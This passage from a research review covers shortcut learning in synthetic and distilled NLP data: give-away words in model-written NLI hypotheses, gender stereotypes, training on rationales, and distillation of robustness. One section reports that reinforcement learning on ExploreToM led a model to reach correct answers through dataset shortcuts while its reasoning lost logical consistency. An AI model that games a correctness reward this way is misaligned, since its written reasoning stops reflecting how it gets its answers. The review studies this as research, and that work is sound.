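| Mistral | There* (16,707), outdoors* (1,055), three (720) | be (5,154), trying (4,875), may (3,815) | sitting* (14,564), bench (8,545), not (8,068) |
| GPT-4 | person (11,764), outdoors* (8,182), There* (3,794) | to* (7,087), for (5,791), friends (3,439) | swimming (16,281), pool (14,638), sleeping (2,326) |

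The models' give-aways are much more frequent than the crowd workers'. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. One reason is that a single model wrote them all. Another is that the crowd workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, whereas GPT-4 received each premise in a separate prompt, with no record of what it had already written.

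### Where the shared cues come from

Mistral's heavy use of "There" and "sitting" probably comes from the worked example in the instructions, since language models often copy features of their prompts. The example's three hypotheses are "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The example may have shaped the crowd workers' habits too.

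However, the example does not explain the GPT-4 result very well. None of GPT-4's ten most frequent give-aways for contradiction appear in the prompt, while three of Mistral's do. If the example were the main source of shared cues, classifiers trained on SNLI should do especially well on Mistral's hypotheses. They do worst on those, although Mistral's wrong labels may be part of the reason. Changing the example would be a more direct test, but Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt.

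The models may also have seen SNLI during pretraining. To check for copying, Proebsting and Poliak compared each generated hypothesis with the human one for the same premise and label. They divided the number of distinct words the two shared by the number of distinct words across both. The average was about 0.2 for each model. A paraphrase could also score low, so for their 2025 study they read thousands of examples and concluded that the models were not merely rewording SNLI.

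But a model can pick up a dataset's patterns without copying its sentences. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 on SNLI and had it write new examples. They then used the *z*-statistic described above to remove every example with a feature strongly associated with its label, which eliminated about 85% of what GPT-2 had written. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to settle the matter with models whose training data is public, but the ones they tried could not write accurate entailments.

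The word counts leave it unclear whether GPT-4 was reproducing SNLI's habits. If it were, one would expect "sleeping" to be its most common contradiction, but "swimming" is seven times as frequent. However, "swimming" was already a cue for contradiction in SNLI. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes counts 1,844 uses of "swimming in" in SNLI's training set, 83% of them in contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak trained their SNLI classifiers on about a quarter of that set, so the phrase probably appeared a few hundred times in their training data, which would be enough for the classifiers to recognise GPT-4's most repeated contradiction.

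A third explanation is that people and models solve the writing task in the same way. A model can also use the crowd workers' quick methods. Swimming and sitting rule out most other activities, as sleeping does, and the words "to" and "for", which give away GPT-4's neutral examples, are what one would expect if the model was adding a purpose.

Proebsting and Poliak favour this explanation, and it fits one detail of the accuracy table. If the strategies are shared but the words differ, BERT should have an advantage over naive Bayes, because BERT can treat related words alike. Its advantage was 4 to 8 points when the training and test hypotheses came from the same writer, and 14 points when the classifiers were trained on GPT-4's hypotheses and tested on SNLI. Memory of SNLI may still play some part. But if the strategy comes from the task itself, rewriting the prompt's example will remove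 only some of the cues.

### Stereotypes

In their 2025 study, Proebsting and Poliak also looked for social stereotypes, using pointwise mutual information to find the words most associated with terms for gender, race and age. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "woman" was associated with "oven", "baking" and "heels", and "man" with "suit", "mowing" and "tie". SNLI had similar associations, such as "woman" with "lipstick" and "men" with "wrestling". The results for race and age were less clear, perhaps because the models mentioned race much less often than people did.

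In some contradictions, the hypothesis changed the gender of the people in the premise. Premises about women led to hypotheses about men, football or business meetings. A student model could learn that a change of gender signals a contradiction, and a hypothesis-only classifier would miss this cue.

### How models learn from synthetic data

Give-away words are one reason an example might be too easy. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, measure how easy each example is without looking for particular words. They train a model on a dataset and repeatedly record the probability it gives to each example's correct label. If that probability is *p*ₜ at step *t* of *T*, the example's confidence γ and variability σ are

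$$\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\gamma)^2}$$

A third measure, correctness, is the share of steps at which the model's top answer is right. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99 has a confidence of 0.95 and a variability of 0.04, so it is easy. One with probabilities of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.50 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.24, so it is ambiguous. An example with low confidence and low variability is hard.

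Lago and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama, Olmo and Gemma families write data for four tasks, none of them NLI: judging sentiment, identifying emotions, tagging parts of speech and parsing sentences. For sentiment and emotion, most of the synthetic datasets were easier to learn than the human ones. For parsing, the opposite was true, probably because the models often wrote invalid parses. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even when the researchers explicitly asked for ambiguous examples.

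They then trained models on selected thirds of each dataset and tested them on human-written text. On a sentiment task with five labels, training on the full human dataset gave an accuracy of 58.1%, and training on its easiest third, the examples with the highest confidence, gave 56.5%. The full synthetic datasets gave 38–43%, but their easiest thirds gave between 17.6% and 38.6%.

That is what one would expect if many easy synthetic examples can be solved from a stock phrase, but Lago and colleagues did not test for this. Some of the low scores may reflect failed training runs, since a random third of Olmo's data also gave 17.6%. When they instead selected the examples with the highest correctness, the synthetic datasets gave much higher scores, 35.5–42.4%.

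### Whether the students fail

In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) call give-away words a first-order effect, meaning a difference in the data itself rather than in the models trained on it. Proebsting and Poliak did not train any students on full premise-hypothesis pairs, and they say it is unclear how much the artifacts would harm a student trained that way.

Zhang and Pavlick trained such students and found no consistent fall in their scores on HANS. Their generator was Llama-2 7B, trained on MNLI. In its output, 3.9% of the entailed hypotheses contained only words from the premise, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. But this full overlap was also about twice as common as in MNLI under the other two labels, so a hypothesis with full overlap was an entailment 92% of the time in the synthetic data and 90% of the time in MNLI. The shortcut came up more often but was hardly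 more reliable, which may explain why the students' scores did not consistently fall.

Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased dataset by selecting synthetic examples so that all the entailment examples, and no others, had full word overlap. The accuracy of students trained on it fell towards 0% on the HANS examples where the overlap heuristic fails, so machine-written data can teach the shortcut if the correlation is strong enough. These results concern word overlap, and HANS would not test whether a student had learned to associate swimming pools with contradiction.

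Some machine-written data makes students more robust. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) started with the quarter of MNLI that had the highest variability during training. They built a group of five similar MNLI examples around each of several of these examples, and prompted GPT-3 with each group to write new examples in the same pattern. Crowd workers then assigned the labels. On the resulting 107,885 examples, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on an equal amount of MNLI. A student trained on WANLI scored 89.3% on HANS, while one trained on MNLI, which is four times larger, scored 78.1%.

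WANLI's human labels may be an important difference from Proebsting and Poliak's data. If GPT-3 falls back on a stock phrase when imitating contradictions, a person can still label the result neutral. This evidently happened often, since GPT-3 imitated equal numbers of examples from each label but only 15% of the final dataset was labeled contradiction. WANLI still has words that help predict the label, such as "second" and "was". Liu and colleagues could not afford to test which steps of their method mattered.

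The shortcuts in generated data also depend on the generator. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that a 3-billion-parameter generator often wrote entailments by copying part of the premise and contradictions by adding a negation. They switched to a 540-billion-parameter model, which wrote more varied hypotheses, and produced about 685,000 examples in 38 domains. Students trained on these examples were better than students trained on MNLI at judging whether one text is consistent with another. They also did better on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. The largest student's score on PAWS rose from 83.1 to 87.1 (chance is 50).

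Developers can also remove artifacts after the text is written. Wu and colleagues retrained their generator to avoid the strongest cues, then filtered both SNLI and the generated examples. A BERT student trained on the filtered data scored 82.8% on SNLI's hard subset, up from 80.3%, but lost about 2 points on the ordinary test set. Their filtered datasets raised scores on HANS by up to 13.3 points.

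Jaimes kept hypotheses with give-away phrases and had a language model edit their premises so that the label changed. A small student labeled both versions correctly 63.5% of the time before training on these pairs and 81.0% afterwards. But the same method produced the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the language model's editing style.

In all of these experiments, the student reads the machine-written text and then chooses a label, whereas in rationale distillation it learns to write the teacher's text. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool". A teacher could justify that label by writing that nobody can hike in the wilderness and swim in a pool at the same time, or that captions about swimming are usually false. The hypothesis-only score would be the same with either rationale,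 but the first gives the student a reason to read the premise.

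## Training on explanations when the data contains a misleading cue

A rationale that gives a sound reason for an answer might lead a student away from a shortcut in the data. Two teams tested this, mostly with human-written rationales, and their results seem to conflict. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023), Ludan, Meng and colleagues found that models trained on rationales lost much less accuracy to a misleading cue. Ross and colleagues (2022) found that rationales helped when training data was scarce but often did harm when it was plentiful.

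| | Ludan and colleagues | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | Planted, usually a perfect predictor of the label | Artifacts already in the data |
| Tasks | NLI, fact checking, plausibility, offensive posts | NLI, everyday multiple-choice questions |
| Models | GPT-3 (2.7 to 175 billion parameters), OPT, T5, BART | T5, BART, GPT-2 (140 to 774 million parameters) |
| Training examples | 1,000, with some tests at 4,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
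| Writers of the rationales | People, and GPT-3 in one test | People |
| Order | Rationale, then answer | Answer, then rationale |

### A planted cue

Ludan and colleagues planted each cue by choosing which examples to keep. In one training set, the first noun was plural in all 500 examples with the positive label and in none of the 500 with the negative label. Other cues were the length of the text and the tense of its first verb. To create a cue that people would struggle to notice, they used an algorithm to sort the texts into two clusters by similarity, then chose examples so that the cluster predicted the label. They tested the models on 500 ordinary examples, in which the cue had little or no connection to the label.

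They measured how far accuracy fell compared with a model trained in the same way on data without the cue. They also measured the correlation between the cue and the model's answers. This second measure is close to the gap *G* used above to define inheritance, which is accuracy where the shortcut works minus accuracy where it fails. Suppose the cue appears in half of the test examples, has no connection to the label, and the model gives both answers equally often. If *ŷ* = 1 is the answer that went with the cue in training, then

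$$\text{correlation} = P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{cue}) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{no cue}) = G$$

A model that always follows the cue has a correlation of 1 and an accuracy of 50%.

The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the four cues. Each cell gives the figure for label-only training, followed by the figure for training with rationales. The SBIC averages printed in the paper do not match its results for the individual cues, so the table uses averages calculated from those results.

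| Task | Accuracy, no planted cue | Accuracy, planted cue | Correlation with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does the premise entail the hypothesis?) | 91.6 / 89.2 | 71.4 / 84.4 | 0.49 / 0.18 |
| CREAK (is the claim true?) | 84.2 / 85.0 | 69.1 / 79.1 | 0.54 / 0.23 |
| SBIC (is the post offensive?) | 79.0 / 75.0 | 68.4 / 70.8 | 0.37 / 0.29 |
| ComVE (which sentence makes more sense?) | 97.0 / 95.6 | 91.9 / 91.7 | 0.14 / 0.09 |

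Training on rationales helped most on e-SNLI and CREAK, where models trained only on labels relied heavily on the cue. On ComVE, label-only models relied little on the cue, so rationales had less room to help.

How much training on rationales protected the model also depended on the cue. When Ludan and colleagues tied the e-SNLI label to words such as "woman" and "girl" in the premise, rationales raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. When they tied the SBIC label to the "@" sign, which marks a username, the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue was 0.99 with label-only training and 0.92 with rationales. They suggest that a single-character cue is unusually easy to learn.

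The fall in accuracy is a misleading measure for weak models, which have little accuracy to lose. On e-SNLI, planted cues lowered the accuracy of BART, the smallest model tested, by only 2.1 points when it trained with rationales and by 30.6 points when it trained on labels alone. But the version trained with rationales scored 46.2% without planted cues, which is worse than guessing. With the cues, it averaged 44.1%, while the label-only version averaged 55.0%.

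### Natural artifacts

Ross and colleagues left the training data as it was. They used NLI examples from SNLI with crowd workers' rationales from e-SNLI, and multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA with rationales from ECQA. They trained more than 700 models to average each result over five or ten random seeds. For NLI, they tested the models on HANS, on SNLI pairs that people had edited to change the label, and on hard subsets of the kind described earlier.

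With 1,000 NLI examples, rationales raised the accuracy of BART-large from 84.6% to 85.7% on the ordinary test set, from 71.2% to 73.0% on the edited pairs, and from 73.8% to 75.9% on the hard subset. The gap between easy and hard examples shrank by 2.0 points, but the standard error of that change was 1.9, so the change may be noise. The HANS results were not very informative at this training size. The label-only model scored 50.2%, which is what a model would get by following the heuristics everywhere, and rationales added 0.4 points.

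With more data, rationales lowered scores on the hard subsets for the smaller BART model and both GPT-2 models, though not for BART-large. With rationales, the T5 models did worse on HANS at every amount of data, but the larger one had a smaller gap between easy and hard examples when trained on 5,000 or more examples. On CommonsenseQA, most changes on the hard subset were about as large as their standard errors.

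### Why the results differ

The strength of the cue explains part of the conflict. Ludan and colleagues varied it for the cluster cue on e-SNLI by adding counterexamples to the training data. When the correlation between cue and label was 0.6, label-only training gave 85.8% accuracy and rationales gave 82.8%. At 0.8, where the cue gives the right label for about 90% of the training examples, rationales were ahead by 87.0% to 84.2%. With a perfect cue, they were ahead by 79.8% to 61.4%. (In the main experiment, both scores for this last condition were about 9 points higher, so individual scores vary a good deal.)

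Natural artifacts are often weaker than that. Gururangan and colleagues' word-overlap figures for SNLI imply a correlation of about 0.24 between full overlap and entailment, well within the range where rationales reduced accuracy. But SNLI contains many artifacts, and Ludan and colleagues did not test combinations of weak cues.

Cue strength may also explain why more data had opposite effects. Ludan and colleagues increased some training sets from 1,000 to 4,000 examples while keeping the cue perfect. When they tied the SBIC label to verb tense, label-only accuracy fell from 78.6% to 65.4%, while accuracy with rationales fell only from 77.4% to 77.0%. The added examples gave the student more evidence for the cue and none against it, whereas adding SNLI examples also adds counterexamples, from which a label-only student can learn that the cue is unreliable. The larger runs also used fewer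 passes through the data and a different learning rate, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding data.

The effect of rationales also depends on model size. Averaged over all tasks and cues, rationales raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but by only 1.8 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. Without a planted cue, they lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the large model and 13.2 for the small one. Ross and colleagues, whose models were all smaller than these two, also found that the larger model in a family usually benefited more.

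#### Which comes first, the rationale or the answer

In Ludan and colleagues' experiments, the model writes its rationale first, so the answer can depend on what the rationale says. Ross and colleagues' models write the answer first. With *q* for the question, *a* for the answer and *p* for the rationale, as before, the loss for this order is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log \pi(a_k \mid q, a_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi(p_t \mid q, a, p_{<t})$$

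The first sum is the loss for label-only training. The model gives its answer before it writes its rationale, so the rationale it writes cannot affect that answer. Training on rationales can still affect the answer, but only by changing the weights that produce both.

BART-base appears in both studies, and its results suggest that a small model that writes poor rationales loses less accuracy if it answers first. With 1,000 e-SNLI examples and no planted cue, Ludan and colleagues saw its accuracy fall from 85.6% to 46.2% when it had to write a rationale before answering. In Ross and colleagues' version, which put the answer first and had three labels instead of two, accuracy was 75.4% without rationales and 75.6% with them. Ross and colleagues also included a copy of each question with the answer alone, which probably helped.

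#### What the rationale says

Both teams also trained models on mismatched rationales. Ludan and colleagues gave each example a rationale from another example with the same label. On e-SNLI and CREAK, these still raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points when the data contained a planted cue, compared with 10.3 for the real rationales. Ludan and colleagues suggest that writing any rationale may distract the model from the cue, but they did not test this. Mismatched rationales lowered the accuracy of Ross and colleagues' BART-large on the hard subset by 2.5 points. They also widened its gap between easy and hard examples by 4.2 points, though with a standard error of 2.9.

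Training on rationales can lower a model's accuracy even when the rationales are relevant. On CommonsenseQA, rationales for the correct option raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while rationales against the wrong options lowered it by 4.1 points. Cutting the longer rationales to the maximum length used for the others did not remove the harm. But GPT-2-medium improved with both kinds, so whether a rationale helps depends partly on the model.

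### Gains with the answer first

The order of answer and rationale cannot fully explain the difference in results. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, also put the answer first, with outputs such as "No it is neutral because...", and most of their scores rose. The amount of data cannot explain the difference either, because they trained on a third of e-SNLI and a third of Adversarial NLI, which is more data than Ross and colleagues used. Each cell in the table gives accuracy for label-only training, then for training with rationales. The last two columns cover two of the heuristics that HANS tests.

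| Model | SNLI, hard subset | Adversarial NLI, last round | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large (400 million) | 81.5 / 84.9 | 46.5 / 59.6 | 27.3 / 63.7 | 22.4 / 63.8 |
| T5-large (770 million) | 82.1 / 88.7 | 49.4 / 68.0 | 35.6 / 27.6 | 19.6 / 9.9 |
| T5-3B (3 billion) | 84.0 / 89.7 | 57.9 / 74.8 | 46.3 / 30.3 | 38.6 / 17.1 |

On HANS, rationales helped BART but hurt T5. Ross and colleagues had also found that rationales hurt T5. Neither study establishes why, though Ross and colleagues speculate that differences in pretraining are responsible. A model can evidently improve on one test of shortcuts while getting worse on another.

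The improvements on Adversarial NLI are surprisingly large. Even a T5 model with 60 million parameters rose from 40.4% to 59.1% on the last round, higher than its 52.5% on the first. The examples in later rounds were written to fool stronger models, so one would expect lower scores on them. Kavumba and colleagues do not discuss this.

One paper argues that rationales stop models from using superficial cues, based mainly on a test in which models got only the hypothesis. A model trained on labels scored 63.7%, while one trained with rationales scored 33.1%, no better than guessing. But the 33.1% could reflect a failure to handle incomplete inputs rather than resistance to shortcuts. Another test in the paper suggests that some kinds of training text can break a model altogether. When random words replaced the rationales, accuracy fell to 0%. A model that had only stopped using cues would still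 be right about a third of the time by guessing, so these models had probably stopped producing valid labels.

### When a model writes the rationales

In the test most relevant to distillation, Ludan and colleagues replaced the human rationales with ones written by GPT-3. They started with a pool of ten examples that had human-written rationales. They showed GPT-3 ten examples from the pool and a new question with its correct label, asked for a rationale, and added the result to the pool. They repeated this until every training example had a rationale. The student was the same 175-billion-parameter model.

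These rationales worked nearly as well as human ones. Compared with label-only training, they raised accuracy when a planted cue was present by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, while human rationales raised it by 10.0 and 13.1. The teacher's text also made the student rely less on the cue, lowering the correlation between the cue and the student's answers by 0.35 on CREAK and 0.22 on e-SNLI. If those correlations approximate *G*, inheritance was about −35 and −22 points.

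However, this teacher had no particular reason to rely on the shortcut. Ludan and colleagues had planted the cue in the questions and labels, and GPT-3 only had to explain a label it was given. It was unlikely to write that a claim is true because its first noun is plural. The experiment shows that a teacher's text can weaken a correlation in the task data, but a teacher that had learned the cue might write rationales that strengthen it.

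Later studies used model-written rationales on many more tasks, though without testing for shortcuts. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 datasets and kept those that led to the correct answer. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B to write the rationale before the answer. Its accuracy was more than 40 points higher than with label-only training on each of four mathematics datasets, but lower on 11 of the 18 datasets.

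To test whether the extra text itself lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with a meaningless sequence of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop. They also examined 100 questions that the label-only student got right and the student trained on rationales got wrong. In 75 the rationale was illogical or missed the point, in 23 it only restated the problem, and in 2 the answer contradicted it. By contrast, GPT-4o judged all but one of a sample of 360 of the teacher's rationales to be helpful.

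Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the questions into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

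Here *n*ₘ is the number of questions in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of questions. Students trained on rationales had a lower error than students trained only on labels on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five datasets with the largest improvement, the average error was 0.06 for students trained on rationales and 0.51 for students trained only on labels.

A well-calibrated student can still rely on a shortcut. If a cue gives the right answer for 90% of the test questions, a student that follows it with 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero. On data where the cue fails, the same student would give wrong answers with high confidence.

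#### Keeping the answer from getting lost

Rationales can reduce accuracy partly because they make up most of the text the student trains on. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining rationales and labels. A commercial model, Hunyuan-turbo, wrote the rationales after seeing the correct labels. The students were Qwen1.5 models, and the table gives their average scores on five Chinese language tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification.

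| Training | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Answer, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate tasks, one combined loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Training with either of the usual orders gave lower scores than label-only training at every size. In the last two rows, the student learned to write the answer and the rationale as separate tasks, and answered the test questions without writing a rationale. The method in the last row averages the loss over answer tokens and over rationale tokens separately, then adds the two averages. In the earlier example of a 500-token rationale and a 5-token answer, this raises the answer's share of the weight from 1% to 50%.

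This may explain some of the harm that Ross and colleagues observed. They found early on that models did worse without the extra copies of each question that gave the answer but no rationale, and they suspected that those models focused too much on writing rationales. Shi and colleagues did not test whether separate losses change how much a student relies on shortcuts.

### Reasoning that adapts to the shortcut

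All of these experiments trained models on rationales that were supplied to them. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to produce their own reasoning on data containing shortcuts, using reinforcement learning rather than distillation. The model wrote its reasoning and then an answer. It received one reward for using the right format and another for a correct answer, but none for good reasoning.

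The task was theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe or want. One dataset, ExploreToM, has stories in which characters move objects around, often while others are out of the room. Many of its questions can be answered without working out what anyone believes. If a question asks about a room and the story mentions or emphasises only one, naming that room is right 98% of the time. For questions about containers, naming the last one mentioned is right 72% of the time. Using only these two rules gives the right answer to 87% of the questions.

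A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.0% on ExploreToM before training and 94.3% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. On a different dataset, Hi-ToM, its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Training without written reasoning gave almost the same results, 96.1% on ExploreToM and 34.0% on Hi-ToM, so writing out the reasoning did little to prevent the fall. The fall is not a pure measure of lost reasoning ability, because Hi-ToM has its own strong shortcut, which differs from those in ExploreToM.

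Zhong and colleagues also had language models rate the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM cut the average score for logical consistency from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10. The score for faithfulness, which measures whether the reasoning sticks to the events in the story, rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Reinforcement learning alone did not cause the drop in logical consistency, because the same kind of training raised that score from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM, a dataset in which the researchers had found no shortcuts.

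Ludan and colleagues' results probably differ from the theory-of-mind model's because their models had to reproduce rationales that gave real reasons and ignored the planted cue. The theory-of-mind model could write anything that led to a correct answer, and on ExploreToM the easiest way to get one was a shortcut.

Zhong and colleagues did not use the resulting model as a teacher. If someone did, its scores suggest that a correctness filter would keep about 94% of its reasoning on questions like those in ExploreToM. Also checking that the reasoning mentions only events from the story would remove little more, because the model's faithfulness score, which measures this, is high.

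## Whether robustness and bias pass from teacher to student

Cheng and colleagues found that students lost part of their teacher's robustness to shortcuts when trained with output-probability distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text. Other researchers trained students on teacher-written text and found that they did not simply copy their teachers' social biases either.

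### Distilling a robust teacher's probabilities

Cheng and colleagues trained teachers and students of five sizes, from a two-layer BERT to a 24-layer one, on two text datasets, MNLI and QQP, and two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the image datasets, an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. Most waterbirds in Waterbirds appear in front of water, and most of the blond people in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, are women.

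They measured reliance on shortcuts by the spurious gap, a model's score on ordinary test data minus its score on data where the shortcuts fail. The second score comes from HANS for MNLI, from PAWS for QQP, and for images from whichever group the model classifies worst, such as waterbirds on land. The spurious gap resembles the gap *G* used above to define inheritance, except that ordinary test data already includes some examples on which the shortcut fails.

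To make models robust, Cheng and colleagues used eight published debiasing methods. Several of these combine the main model with a deliberately biased one, in what is called a product of experts. In one version, the biased model sees only the hypothesis. If it gives label *k* the probability *b*ₖ and the main model gives it *p*ₖ, their combined probability is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

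Training adjusts the main model to raise *q* for the correct label. Suppose the main model gives each of three labels a probability of one third, so that *q* equals *b*. If *b* is 0.9 for the correct label, based on the hypothesis alone, the loss is only 0.11 and the main model learns little from the example. If the hypothesis suggests a wrong label and *b* is 0.05 for the correct one, the loss is 3.0. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels are hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. At test time, it is used without the biased model. Another version uses a two-layer BERT as the biased model, so nobody has to know the shortcut in advance.

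They compared each student with its teacher and with a model of the same size that was trained with the same debiasing method but without a teacher. The table gives averages over datasets and model families, in points. The last three rows show attempts to improve the result.

| Distillation | Teacher's lead on ordinary data | Teacher's lead where shortcuts fail | Extra spurious gap compared with no teacher |
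|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| With cleaner training data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Through a chain of ever smaller students | 3.6 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 |

Students scored 7.3 points lower than their teachers on data where shortcuts fail and 5.1 points lower on ordinary data. These losses would widen the spurious gap, the difference between scores on the two kinds of data, by only 2.2 points. The paper reports a 12.7-point difference between the teachers' and students' gaps, so the size of the change is uncertain.

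Distillation made little difference compared with training without a teacher. The gap between scores on ordinary data and scores on data where shortcuts fail was 2.2 points wider for distilled students, mostly because they scored about 1.4 points higher on ordinary data. They scored only about 0.7 points lower where shortcuts fail.

A stronger teacher did not reliably help. In one setting without debiasing, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one raised a tiny student's spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Tiny students agreed less often with their teachers as the teachers grew. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student cannot imitate a much larger teacher. Consistent with this, students close to their teacher's size kept more of its robustness.

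They also compared how corresponding layers of the student and teacher represented the input. On ordinary data, the representations were similar in the early, middle and late layers. On data where shortcuts fail, those in the middle and late layers diverged. Cheng and colleagues had suspected differences in attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, but this comparison covers the layers' representations as a whole, not attention specifically.

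In a second analysis, Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each component, or circuit of components, affects the model's output. Attention heads had a moderately positive effect in the teachers and a negative one in the distilled students, which relied more on the layers that process each word separately. They attribute this to training the students to match only the teachers' final output. But attention heads also had a negative effect in students trained without a teacher, so the reversal may have more to do with the students' size than with distillation.

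### A shortcut the teacher does not use

Cleaner data reduced the extra gap more than the other two remedies did, which suggests that the data supplies much of the shortcut. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, had earlier found more direct evidence. They trained teachers to minimise the loss on whichever group of examples they handled worst, then distilled them on data that still contained the shortcut. The student's loss combined the dataset's labels with the teacher's probabilities:

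$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

With α at 0.5 the two terms have equal weight, and with α at 1 the student ignores the labels. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, a set of online comments that models must classify as toxic or not, the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

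| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student, labels only | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, labels and teacher (α = 0.5) | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Student, teacher only (α = 1) | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Student, last layer transplanted | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Student debiased without a teacher | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |

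Dropping the labels raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, including by 22.4 points on CelebA. Training on the labels had evidently led the student to learn a shortcut that its teacher avoided.

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% for the teacher to 46.2% for the student. Only about 10 points of that fall are specific to the worst group, because the student's average accuracy was also 22.8 points below the teacher's.

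Whether these teachers helped depends on which student the distilled students are compared with. Every distilled student did far better on the worst group than a student trained on labels alone. But the standard mixture of labels and teacher did worse on all four datasets than a student with its own debiasing. The debiased student had an advantage, however, because its training used annotations of the shortcut, which the distilled students lacked.

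Lee and Lee's method copies the teacher's last layer into the student and freezes it. The student then trains its other layers to produce the same features as the teacher's, with extra weight on examples that a separate, biased model gets wrong. The extra weight matters a lot on Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the less common background. Without the extra weight, the worst group's accuracy was 71.4%, below that of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities alone.

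They also matched features on ImageNet, a general collection of images, instead of the biased training images, and dropped the extra weighting. The worst group's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 82.1% on Waterbirds but fell from 89.0% to 80.6% on CelebA. Images without the shortcut can help, but they may also teach the student less about the task.

#### Digits in the corner of a photograph

*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* separates the teacher's effect from the data's more cleanly. The teachers were image classifiers that already recognised five kinds of wading bird with at least 97% accuracy. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into one corner of the students' training images. Each kind of bird had its own digit, so spoonbills always came with a 0 and flamingos with a 1. In the test images, the digits were random.

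The simplest method, "output only", trains students to match the teacher's probabilities, without labels. SubDistill also matches the student's internal activations to the part of the teacher's activations that matters for recognising these birds. Each cell below gives the student's test accuracy with output-only training, then with SubDistill. Guessing would score 20%.

| Teacher and student | No digits | Digits on half the images | Digits on all images |
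|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 90.8 / 93.6 | 83.9 / 91.7 | 45.6 / 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0 / 96.8 | 62.7 / 92.7 | 32.0 / 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 / 96.4 | 72.7 / 92.1 | 24.0 / 58.3 |

The digits barely affected the teachers, which scored between 97.2% and 99.6% in every condition. But on the training images, the bird and the digit led to the same answer, so the teachers' probabilities did not push the student to use the bird rather than the digit. In a second test, the researchers swapped the digit or covered another part of the image and measured how much the student's output changed. The test confirmed that students trained on outputs alone depended mainly on the corner with the digit, whereas SubDistill's students depended more on the bird.

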